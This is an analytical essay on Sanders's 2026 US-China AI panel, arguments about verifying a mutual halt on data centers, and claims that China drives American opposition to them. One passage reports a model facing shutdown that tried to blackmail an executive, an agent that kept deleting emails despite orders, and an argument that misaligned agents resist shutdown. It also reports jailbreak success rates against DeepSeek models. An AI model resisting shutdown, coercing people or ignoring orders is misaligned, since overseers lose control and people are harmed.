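McCormick's concern would carry more weight against closer cooperation. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his office released on May 11, Sanders proposed letting top scientists from the two countries "share technical information" and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behavior. The risk would depend on what they shared. A test that detects whether a model is deceiving its users could make AI safer in both countries, but details of how an American company trained the model could help a Chinese competitor catch up. Some safety research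 reveals a little of both kinds of information, so unlike the public panel, this exchange would need rules to separate them.

### Sanders's reply

Sanders answered his critics on April 29, a few hours before the event. He told reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". Trump was planning a trip to China in May. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) named the critics as Bessent and Andreessen. It reported that Sanders also accepted that the two countries were competing, but said that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" to make AI safe.

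The comparison with Trump is a strong reply to the complaint about legitimacy, because a visit from the American president gives the Chinese leadership far more prestige than a senator's video call with two professors. The comparison also makes Crawford's accusation look selective, unless he thought Trump's trip threatened national security too.

It is a weaker reply to Bessent. A president meets foreign leaders to bargain for the United States. Sanders had no authority to do that, and Bessent was objecting to foreigners giving advice on American regulation. The best answer to that objection is that Congress can listen to advice without taking it.

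Sanders also oversimplified a little by calling his guests "scientists." Zeng is a scientist, but Xue is a public policy scholar, and both advise their government. Sanders could have admitted this without weakening his case. If he wanted his concerns to reach the Chinese leadership, guests with connections to it were more useful.

Some people who shared Sanders's worries about AI wanted a tougher approach to China. Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to interest conservatives in AI safety. He told Axios that the US government had to talk to China about AI "from a position of strength". His position allows for talks, but only between governments. The Trump administration soon moved toward such talks, and Sheehan said that after the May summit Bessent himself appeared to be leading the American side.

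## What was said at the Capitol panel, and the response

All four speakers on the Capitol panel thought AI could escape human control and wanted the United States and China to work together to prevent it. Their best argument was that neither country would gain from a race to build a machine it could not control. But they did not explain how either government could check that the other had stopped, which a reciprocal pause would require.

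### How dangerous the speakers thought AI was

Sanders began by asking whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating the danger of AI. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Tegmark called such figures "sugarcoating," according to the transcript published by Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter about China. He thought the risk was probably far above 20 percent if AI development continued without regulation. Krueger put it above 50 percent if governments did nothing.

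Krueger said the danger would come from AI agents, not chatbots. He said developers cannot reliably give an agent the goals they intend, or tell afterwards whether they have succeeded. An agent with a slightly different goal would have a reason to resist being shut down, because it could not reach that goal once it was off. His example was an agent that kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails after repeated orders to stop. Tegmark described an experiment in which a model facing shutdown tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Both cases are evidence that AI can go beyond what people tell it to do, but much weaker evidence that it could defeat people determined to stop it.

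Zeng agreed that nobody has shown how to keep superintelligence safe enough. He also suggested that perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved in the 1930s that some mathematical statements can't be proved and some problems have no general method of solution. That goes too far, because their results rule out a method for checking every possible program, but they don't rule out a proof that one particular system is safe. Zeng's conclusion that developers should make AI as safe as they can before going further doesn't depend on the mathematical argument.

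Zeng and Krueger disagreed about what should come later. Krueger thought human extinction was the most likely result of building superintelligence with anything like today's technology. Zeng said he was not against powerful AI and hoped for a "super altruistic" AI that would live alongside people and other species. Two governments with these views could agree not to build superintelligence now and still disagree about when it would be safe to start.

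### A race with no winner

Tegmark made the argument that bears most directly on China. He said that whoever builds superintelligence first "gets the honor of being the ones that lose control" of the planet. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to be overthrown, he argued, so both have a reason not to build it and to stop anyone else from doing so, even if they do not trust each other.

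Whether this works depends on how likely each government thinks the builder is to lose control. Suppose a government values neither country building superintelligence at 0, building it first and keeping control at +20, a rival doing so at −20, and anyone losing control at −100. Let *p* be the chance that the builder keeps control.

If the rival has stopped, building is worth 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 83 percent. A government that shared Tegmark's view of the danger would therefore stop too, even if it could cheat without being caught, but one that put the danger at 10 percent would be tempted to cheat.

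If the rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, coming first is still worth 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), but coming second is worth −20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), so coming first is better whenever there is any chance of keeping control. Tegmark's argument is therefore a good one for a reciprocal pause but gives little support to a unilateral one. The best reason to slow down alone is that hurried developers probably take more risks, so a country that slowed down might raise *p* for both sides.

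Treasury Secretary Bessent feared losing the AI race instead. *MAD problem*, an article on the obstacles to cooperation, quotes him as telling the Wall Street Journal in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." He and Tegmark agreed that the stakes were enormous but disagreed about whether anyone could win, a question that evidence about chips or electricity will not settle.

Krueger attacked what he called "the myth of inevitability". He said that when he tells people AI needs to slow down, they usually ask about China and assume it would keep going. He replied that the United States had never tried telling China and other countries that AI "could kill us all" and had to stop.

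The two governments had discussed AI's dangers, though, at talks in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says those talks made little progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Nobody seems to have offered a mutual halt, so Krueger's narrower point stands. The talks don't show how Beijing would answer such an offer, but they suggest it might ask for looser export controls in return. Carnegie argues that the United States should refuse any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese promises on safety.

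### Xue Lan's "safe zones"

Xue called the notion of a U.S.-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He said that companies worldwide were competing to build the best model that is also safe and reliable, and that disruptive innovation could change which countries lead.

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, whose governments both restrict the chip trade for national reasons, though companies do compete too. Xue himself had said earlier in the evening that geopolitics made it very hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together. He also blamed the weakness of international efforts on uncertainty about the risks and on the technology moving faster than governments.

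His main proposal was that the two countries find "safe zones", areas where they could cooperate despite their rivalry, starting with safety standards, technology and protocols. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said.

Safe zones would not slow either country down, because American and Chinese scientists could agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities while companies in both countries kept building data centers as fast as they could. Warner or Fetterman could support Xue's proposal and still oppose the moratorium. Xue also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI, which would presumably require more data centers.

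### Xue's account of Chinese regulation

Sanders asked Xue what China was doing about the risks. Xue said it was trying to balance innovation and safety, and described its approach as "agile" and "adaptive".

By "agile", Xue meant that regulators act quickly, accept that their rules will have holes and fix them later. Under this approach, government and companies work together to identify risks instead of playing "cat and mouse", and regulators avoid heavy punishments unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. Pekingnology's transcript has Xue opposing heavy punishment "when it may not work", but *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has "when nudge may work", which makes more sense and is probably what he meant.

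He used "adaptive" to mean that China has regulated AI in stages rather than trying to write one comprehensive law. It began with general principles, then passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and later added rules for particular technologies, such as generative AI. Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which they updated at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. Zeng added the recent example of rules from ten ministries that restrict emotionally close interactions between children and AI that imitates human company.

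Xue admitted that the system had weaknesses but said it had been able to "support China's AI advancement in a balanced way". His description of a government that regulates AI while helping it grow helps the bill's critics. Nothing in his answer suggested that Beijing was considering a halt.

Graves had also objected to the bill's requirement for federal review of AI products before release, arguing that China would not wait. That argument is weaker because China already reviews many public chatbots, and its developers have stayed close behind the Americans. Government review can evidently coexist with fast progress, at least when the government wants both.

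There is less reason to think that the Chinese system controls the most serious risks. In 2025, US government testers tested DeepSeek's models with standard jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safety controls. The models gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote in December that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow, which implies that much of the industry had been doing so.

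### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders drew optimism from the Cold War, saying that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev understood that a nuclear war would be bad for both countries, whatever their differences. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported that he made the same comparison in September, when he urged Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi.

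Tegmark's version of the comparison was about deterrence. The Soviet Union knew that attacking the United States would be suicide, and the Americans knew that the Soviets understood this. This knowledge discouraged both countries from using nuclear weapons, but they still built tens of thousands of warheads. The comparison therefore works only if building superintelligence is more like firing a missile than making one, as it would be if Tegmark is right that the builder loses control. Even then, every government would recognize a nuclear launch, but nobody knows which training run would produce a system that people could not control.

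Limiting the weapons themselves required treaties that each side could check. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country declared how many it had and where they were, and inspectors from the other side confirmed their destruction, nearly 2,700 missiles in all. For 13 years, American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia while their counterparts watched a plant in Utah. Checking was easier because missiles are large and come from few factories, and because the treaty banned the whole class, so a single new missile would have proved cheating.

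Jack Butler, a columnist for the Wall Street Journal's *Free Expression* newsletter, rejected the comparison in a column reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026). He wrote that the Soviets "frequently flouted agreements" and that only credible American force made them comply.

Butler was right that the Soviet Union cheated. It ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and the treaty had no inspection system. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated a separate treaty on missile defenses. American satellites spotted the radar, and after years of American pressure Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States needed a way to detect cheating and something to withhold until the cheating stopped, but in the case of the radar it did not need to threaten force.

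### Could anyone check a halt?

Large data centers are easier to find than germ laboratories because the biggest use as much electricity as a city and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Epoch AI has already estimated the power and compute of Huawei's site at Horinger without Huawei's help. A mutual halt to building very large sites would therefore be one of the easier AI agreements to verify, which is an advantage of Sanders's choice to target data centers.

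Smaller sites would be harder to find. The bill's physical test starts at 20 megawatts. A site of that size with Horinger's ratio of chips to power would hold about 9,500 H100-equivalents, and from above it could look like many other industrial buildings.

Outsiders also cannot count chips well. Epoch AI's high estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times its low one. A ban on upgrading existing sites would be even harder to check from outside, because a company can replace old chips with much better ones without using more electricity. Inspectors on site could count chips and record their serial numbers, but both governments would have to admit foreigners to sites that contain trade secrets and perhaps military work.

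Limits on training would be the hardest to verify, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Inspectors would need reliable records of how the chips had been used. Chip designers could build logging into the chips, and inspectors could check the logs by repeating parts of a training run, but the two countries would have to agree on the method and install it across their data centers. A developer might also split the training among several sites. Better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed, so a strict limit could become loose within a year.

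The Institute for Law & AI notes that, also unlike nuclear weapons, a finished model is computer code that anyone who has it can copy for free and without limit. Inspectors confirmed that missiles were destroyed by watching them being cut up, but no inspector could confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

The institute also calls AI disarmament "a nonstarter", because countries would give up new medicines, inventions and great wealth along with the danger. Tegmark argued at the panel that people could have most of these benefits from AI that is "narrow and controllable", without superintelligence. But a data center that could help cure cancer could also help train a superintelligence. A halt to construction is fairly easy to check and would restrict both uses. A ban on superintelligence alone would mean giving up much less, but would be very hard to verify.

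Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI to disease, and Sanders mentioned pandemics alongside nuclear weapons. A pathogen can escape by accident and harm the country that created it, and Tegmark fears something similar with AI. But the precedent for inspections is discouraging, because China restricted outside investigation of how COVID-19 began.

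### Would China want an agreement?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China strongly favors arms control for AI for two bad reasons. The institute says that Beijing intends to cheat while the United States obeys its own laws, and that limits would suit China because it is behind in developing models.

Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear negotiations at the Carnegie Endowment, described almost the opposite attitude in *MAD problem*. He said Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. They remember the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and worry that a deal could lock China into second place. According to the same article, some people in China even suspect that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets.

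Both accounts assume that China is behind, and both could be partly right. Beijing may want broad international rules that it helps write, but not a freeze that would preserve the American lead. President Xi's public position is consistent with this. In July he said that AI must always stay under human control and opposed placing "one country's security over that of others", according to a Bloomberg column that Jewish World Review carried.

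A serious problem with a reciprocal pause on data centers is that the United States would keep its large lead in compute if both countries stopped building now. American negotiators could easily accept that, but Chinese officials would have strong reason to refuse unless they were very frightened of AI or got something in return, such as chips.

A halt by the United States alone would have mixed effects on a negotiation. Bessent said in May that talks were possible only because the United States was "in the lead", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. If he is right, Sanders's bill would gradually weaken the American position. A smaller American lead might, if Zhao is right, make Beijing less suspicious of a deal, but it would also leave Washington with less to offer.

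The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a more hopeful paper, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The paper collects Chinese statements in favor of AI governance, including some from Xue and Zeng. These statements are good evidence that respected Chinese experts take the danger seriously, but not that the Chinese government would accept limits on its data centers.

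The two governments have found it easier to agree on principles. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement, and suggests regular exchanges about specific risks, without negotiation. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, also thinks a full treaty may be too ambitious while the two countries disagree about which risks are most serious. Xue's safe zones are a similarly modest proposal, and much less than Sanders wanted.

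### What nobody asked

Sanders did not ask Xue or Zeng about his bill, and neither endorsed a halt to data center construction in the United States. No one asked whether China would halt its own construction, although the China objection depends heavily on that question. Xue and Zeng, who both advise the Chinese government, might have answered it, or at least said what Beijing would want in return. The speakers did not discuss export controls either, although the Chinese delegation had made them its priority in Geneva.

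The panel also ignored the Chinese government's political control of AI. Xue came close to the subject when Sanders asked about children. He said that China regulates online information to protect children and for "social safety", and that it had new rules to ensure information was accurate and true. Sanders did not ask who decides what is true. He thanked Xue and asked Tegmark about American companies. One commenter on the transcript regretted that nobody had discussed whether AI could help political elites rule permanently, and suggested asking a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square.

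This was a large omission, because many Americans who want to stay ahead of China fear what its government would do with powerful AI. Tegmark's argument that the race has no winner applies only to AI that nobody can control. A government that could control very capable AI would benefit from winning the race, because it could use the AI to watch and repress people. Someone who fears this more could accept everything Tegmark said about superintelligence and still want the United States to stay ahead until AI came close to that level.

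### Reactions in the United States

The Washington Post's editorial board responded under the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Pekingnology quoted the board as writing that Xue and Zeng had "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That is a loose account of what they said. Xue mentioned UN bodies among efforts he considered fragmented and not effective enough, and Zeng recalled that he had briefed the Security Council. Neither proposed giving the UN control of AI, and their specific suggestions were mostly about cooperation between scientists.

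"Fantasy" is too strong a word for the dialogue Sanders called for that evening, which Trump's own administration was by then considering. The word would fairly describe a quick and complete treaty, because verifying one would be hard and China would gain little from a freeze.

Butler made a fuller case against cooperation than the line quoted from the Post. He compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, the former vice president who opposed confrontation with the Soviet Union in 1948. He also wrote that the Chinese government uses its best technology to repress minorities and monitor everyone else, and that it wants to replace the United States as the leading world power. These are good reasons not to trust Beijing, but Tegmark had argued that the two sides could cooperate without trust. Butler's only reply was his point about Soviet cheating.

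The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* proposed guardrails instead of a pause, covering the largest frontier models, autonomous systems with internet access and AI tools connected to biological laboratories. Many supporters of the panel would welcome those rules, but in an agreement with China they would be harder to verify than a halt to construction.

More sympathetic writers thought Sanders had raised an issue that other politicians avoided. Responsible Statecraft called him the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on AI risk. An opinion piece in Common Dreams praised him for bringing superintelligence into progressive politics and argued that the public could not dismiss it as science fiction while companies treated it "as a business plan". Axios was more neutral. It observed that the AI contest between the United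 States and China had "no clear finish line" and that growing American concern about AI surveillance was complicating the usual contrast between a democracy and an authoritarian state.

Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* used a tax on data centers to explain why national rules on AI need international ones. It proposed an agreement on a minimum rate, like the 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies that 136 countries accepted, and noted that the United States was the main obstacle to that deal. The same reasoning applies to a moratorium, and the history of the minimum tax suggests that American politics could block an agreement even if China were willing to sign.

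Sanders had critics on the left too. Bender and Hanna, who host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, called the recording of the event "a horrifying artifact" and were disappointed to see him going "deeper and deeper into the doomer space". If they are right that people exaggerate the danger of superintelligence, Tegmark's reason for cooperating with China mostly disappears. The complaints about electricity, water and jobs would remain, but resolving most of them wouldn't require China's help.

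### How Tsinghua presented the event

Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, published an account of the panel that described a "joint warning" and a "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars but left out Zeng's disagreement with Krueger. It also gave more detail about the safe zones than Xue did at the panel, listing mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks.

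The institute wrote that Sanders closed by stressing that only international cooperation could balance innovation and safety. Pekingnology's transcript contains no such remark. Sanders ended by talking about "the survival of the human race", and it was Xue who had talked about balancing innovation and safety.

A week later the institute published its own text of Xue's answers, in which Sanders asks him directly about geopolitical rivalry, "the big elephant in the room". But according to Pekingnology, Sanders asked the Chinese guests a general question about the lessons of history. Zeng answered it, and Xue then asked to add something. The institute probably worked from notes prepared before the event, which would also explain the different wording about punishments.

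These small changes make the event sound closer to the Chinese government's preferred message of continued AI growth under sensible rules and international cooperation on safety. Neither of the institute's accounts included Krueger's statement that "we absolutely need to stop it" or mentioned Sanders's bill.

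## Claims that China is behind the opposition to data centers

From May 2026, some critics argued that China was driving the campaign against American data centers, not just benefiting from it. Chinese operators ran covert social media accounts that posted against data centers, but there is little sign that Americans paid attention to them. Nobody has publicly traced money from the Chinese government to a campaign against a data center. Opposition is also so common among both Republicans and Democrats that foreign posts and money probably explain only a small part of it.

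### Sam Lyman's report

The most influential version of the claim came from Sam Lyman, a former senior adviser and chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Lyman is head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes Bitcoin. In *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, which the institute published on May 18, 2026, he alleged that foreign influence came through state media, groups funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and more than $2 billion from foreign billionaires. Lyman was not neutral, since he had also worked for Riot Platforms, a company with AI infrastructure. But he relied mostly on published articles, tax filings and grant lists, which others can check.

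Lyman told WIRED that the Capitol panel had prompted his research, calling it "such an obvious psyop" (psychological operation) (*China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers*, 2026). In the report he described the panel as "the culmination of an influence campaign", although Sanders had endorsed a moratorium more than four months before the panel.

He also wrote, incorrectly, that Xue Lan had criticized American export controls on Chinese television less than three months before the panel and repeated the criticism at the panel. The television interview took place in February 2025, 14 months before the panel, and the panelists did not discuss export controls.

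### Chinese state media

Lyman showed that Chinese state outlets criticize American data centers openly and in English. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising energy prices. China Daily and Global Times published similar pieces the following spring. Lyman wrote that "the asymmetry is what gives the operation away," pointing out that China was then paying up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers.

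This is a double standard, but state media usually praise their own country's industries and criticize those of rivals, so it is weak evidence of a plan to stop American construction. Some of the coverage is also accurate. In June, China Daily's *AI data centers face growing backlash in US* (2026) described "a policy fight over land use, electricity costs and water access", as many American newspapers had.

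Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, counted roughly 700 mentions of the issue in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June for its study *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). About 46 Chinese articles, fewer than two a week, contrasted China's success in building computing infrastructure with American failure. The most blatant fabrications that the study found came from a Russian operation and concerned a data center in Armenia.

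*All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated, reposted or reworked the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", and wrote in its study that foreign governments "did not create this grievance".

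Neither Lyman nor Alethea showed that the messages about data centers had changed a local decision. The timing also weakens Lyman's argument, because the earliest Chinese state media item on data centers in his report dates from October 2025, about two months after towns and counties had begun passing temporary bans.

### Singham's money

Singham is an American who lives in Shanghai. In 2023 a New York Times investigation found that groups he funds closely follow Chinese government positions, share staff and republish one another's articles. Lyman cited a Fox News estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. One of them, the People's Forum, has defended its funding from Singham, calling him "a Marxist comrade" who sold his company and gave most of the proceeds to nonprofits.

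Most of the material Lyman collected from these groups concerns chips. Tricontinental, a think tank that Singham funds, has opposed American export controls since 2021. Sanders's bill includes an export ban that would probably cover China, which is the opposite of what Tricontinental wants. Lyman compared the activists' demands only with the halt in section 3 of the bill.

Lyman's clearest example on data centers is CodePink, an antiwar group cofounded by Singham's wife, Jodie Evans. According to the New York Times, Singham's network supplied about a quarter of CodePink's budget. In January 2026, CodePink criticized Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Wyoming. Lyman did not show that Singham gave the money to fund opposition to data centers or that it came from Beijing.

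Lyman based the link to Beijing on a case in India, where Delhi police called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network in a charge sheet. He writes in his conclusion that the Indian payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese, but a charge sheet is a police accusation, not a court finding.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute published a second report, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, on June 29. This interactive summary lists 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist-Leninist party. It links the campaigns to about $23.6 billion in stalled investment, ten moratoriums, one ban and four scrapped projects. Masley (2026), who generally favors building, writes in a review titled *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that the party shares leaders with some of the groups Singham funds.

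These campaigns were real but made up a small part of the opposition. *In Race for AI Data Center Dominance, China Fans Disinformation in America* (Fu, 2026) cited a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local resistance blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Lyman had counted at least 54 local moratoriums by May. Even if the party deserved full credit for its ten, other people won most of the rest.

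Where the party did take part, its influence is hard to judge. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, reported in November on a coalition that had stopped a project near Atlanta. The headline puts the party "behind" the residents, but the article's summary describes their victory as "aided by" a nearby chapter, a much weaker claim.

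### Money from foreign billionaires

The $2 billion is the largest sum in Lyman's report and has the least to do with China. Six charities with foreign ties gave it to American advocacy groups for many purposes. The main donors Lyman named were Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and the Geneva-based Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker.

Lyman did point out one connection to China, which is that Oak, a foundation in Switzerland, had funded environmental groups working on China's Belt and Road Initiative, a program of infrastructure projects abroad, and one of those groups has its headquarters in Beijing. But that money was going to China rather than coming from it.

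Some groups that oppose data centers have received foreign money. Lyman cited an American Energy Institute report that 12 of them had received more than $39 million, mostly from Swiss, British and Danish donors. That is about 2 percent of the $2 billion, and Lyman did not show how much of the $39 million paid for work on data centers.

The best-documented grant he found was $1,255,000 from the Wyss Foundation in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of many signers of the December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium. The grant came at least 11 months before the letter, and signing a letter requires almost no money.

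Lyman also found it suspicious that Sanders introduced his bill only 107 days after the letter. But Sanders had publicly endorsed the idea eight days after it, and politicians often turn the proposals of friendly groups into bills. Lyman left it to tax authorities, intelligence agencies and enforcers of foreign-agent law to determine whether the three channels he described "formally coordinate".

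### Covert accounts and their reach

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity came on June 10, when OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The report described a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned. Their operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the results on X, often with links to genuine news stories.

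OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", or spread beyond the operators' own activity. Its head of threat investigations, Ben Nimmo, said that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no signs the operation had succeeded. OpenAI needs many data centers and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition to them, so its finding that the campaign had little effect is more believable.

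X announced a larger search on August 27. Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that the company identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which were posting about AI and energy policy. That share, one in a thousand, suggests that data centers were a minor subject for whoever ran the accounts. Walker did not report how many people saw the posts.

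AI industry groups believed the problem was much bigger. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), they said they had been tracking a barrage of what they took to be automated messages. Independent researchers at Graphika, who had followed the subject on several platforms for a year, told WIRED that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation". They had seen no large operation that they could trace to a foreign actor, though they noted one network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies.

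Graphika also found Facebook pages with administrators in Bangladesh that posted AI-generated pictures opposing data centers, probably to make money. 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* counted hundreds of similar pages, with names such as "Life in Texas". Spammers pick subjects that already attract attention, so these pages are better evidence that data centers were unpopular than that someone was trying to make them unpopular.

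Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, which would be harder to detect than a network of fake accounts. But he thought China had no need to, because so many real people already opposed data centers.

### Investigations

On June 4, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers. They said there was "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly fueling the opposition (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). Their letter cited Lyman's report, so it is not independent support for that report. On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, asked the Justice Department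 to investigate.

A federal grand jury in Manhattan was investigating Singham by the end of that month. *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* (Nomani, 2026) cited unnamed sources and described the investigation as being about alleged financial crimes. *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) also cited an unnamed source. The investigation could reveal where Singham's money came from, but neither article suggested that it was about data centers.

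The House Ways and Means Committee pursued the same network. In July it subpoenaed the People's Forum, Tricontinental and the media outlet BreakThrough News concerning $39 million from Singham. This is separate from the $39 million that the American Energy Institute counted. The committee's chairman, Jason Smith of Missouri, complained that the groups had not produced a "single responsive document" (King, 2026, *House panel subpoenas three far-left nonprofits*).

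On September 23, Smith and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, urged the Internal Revenue Service to examine China-linked funding behind the opposition to data centers (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). They also sent the request to Bessent, Lyman's former boss, according to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (Smith, 2026). In October the three nonprofits still faced a deadline to hand over records, and House investigators were threatening to question 21 people under oath, according to WBAP's *Chinese Communist Party-Linked Nonprofits Took Millions In Donations* (2026).

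### Denials and home-grown opposition

Several groups that Lyman named told the Washington Post that they had no Chinese funding or involvement. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary had to withdraw his claim that two local organizations were Chinese "cells". He was developing Stratos, a huge data center in Box Elder County. NPR checked the tax records of one of the organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah, for a story that Michigan Public carried as *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). The group's 2024 revenue was about $200,000, similar to its revenue over the past decade, which seems inconsistent with O'Leary's reported claim of millions of dollars from China. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, according to Richards. He also agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

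Polls show that many Americans share those concerns. In a March Gallup poll, 71 percent opposed an AI data center where they lived, including 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans. Roth (2026) noted in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* that only 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant nearby. University of Pennsylvania surveys found that 49 percent opposed local data centers in February and March, and 61 percent in August. The Gallup and University of Pennsylvania figures may differ because of how the pollsters worded their questions.

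The speed at which public opinion turned against data centers is the best reason to suspect that the opposition had outside help. Masley cites Heatmap polls in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 but opposed a nearby data center by 71 percent to 21 percent in May 2026. Chinese state media and covert accounts were active in those months. So were American developers, who were announcing and building data centers across the country, and American news organizations, which have a far bigger audience in the United States than China Daily does.

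In his report, Lyman listed a fall in support for new data centers in Virginia, from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026, among the effects of foreign funding. But Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, so its residents can learn what living near one is like without a foreign broadcaster. Electricity bills are another local reason for anger, at least in regions where power costs have risen steeply.

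Many of the opponents are Republicans, who are unlikely to support a Marxist party. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reported that Republicans led 55 percent of the opposition. *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026) found unease among rural residents of conservative states. Stacy Garrity, Pennsylvania's Republican state treasurer and a Trump supporter, called for a pause.

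The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily gave the same explanation in *U.S. Public Opposes Data Center Construction, Is China to Blame Again?* (2026), which attributed the opposition mainly to electricity prices. The newspaper has an obvious reason to deny that China is behind the opposition, but the American polls support its explanation.

### Fetterman and Trump take up the charge

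In March, Fetterman argued that the moratorium would help China, calling it "China First". By August he was also saying that China was stirring up the opposition. On August 22 he wrote that China "continues to fuel and benefit from our overreaction", The Center Square reported.

On August 31, President Trump posted that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement". Hours later, Fetterman agreed and added that the Chinese "foment the 'anti' argument through misinformation".

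Trump wrote that China was pleased and could not believe its luck, which implies, if anything, that China had not planned the opposition. Fetterman, by contrast, claimed that China was a cause of it. He was right that Chinese accounts had tried to inflame the debate, but "foment" overstates what OpenAI and X found. "Misinformation" is also a poor description of much of the material, which often repeated or linked to genuine American reporting.

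Senator McCormick of Pennsylvania wrote more cautiously on August 27 that Chinese money "may be funding" groups that oppose data centers, which fairly described what House Republicans were investigating. In May, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had warned that telling Americans the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message", according to Domino Theory.

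### What would show that China caused it

Representative Guthrie, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, set out the reasoning behind many of these claims in March. If you were China, he asked, "what would you want to do to keep Americans from building data centers"? He answered that China would use America's free press to influence people. This shows that China has a motive, and Beijing may well welcome a slower American build-out, but that does not establish that China is behind the opposition.

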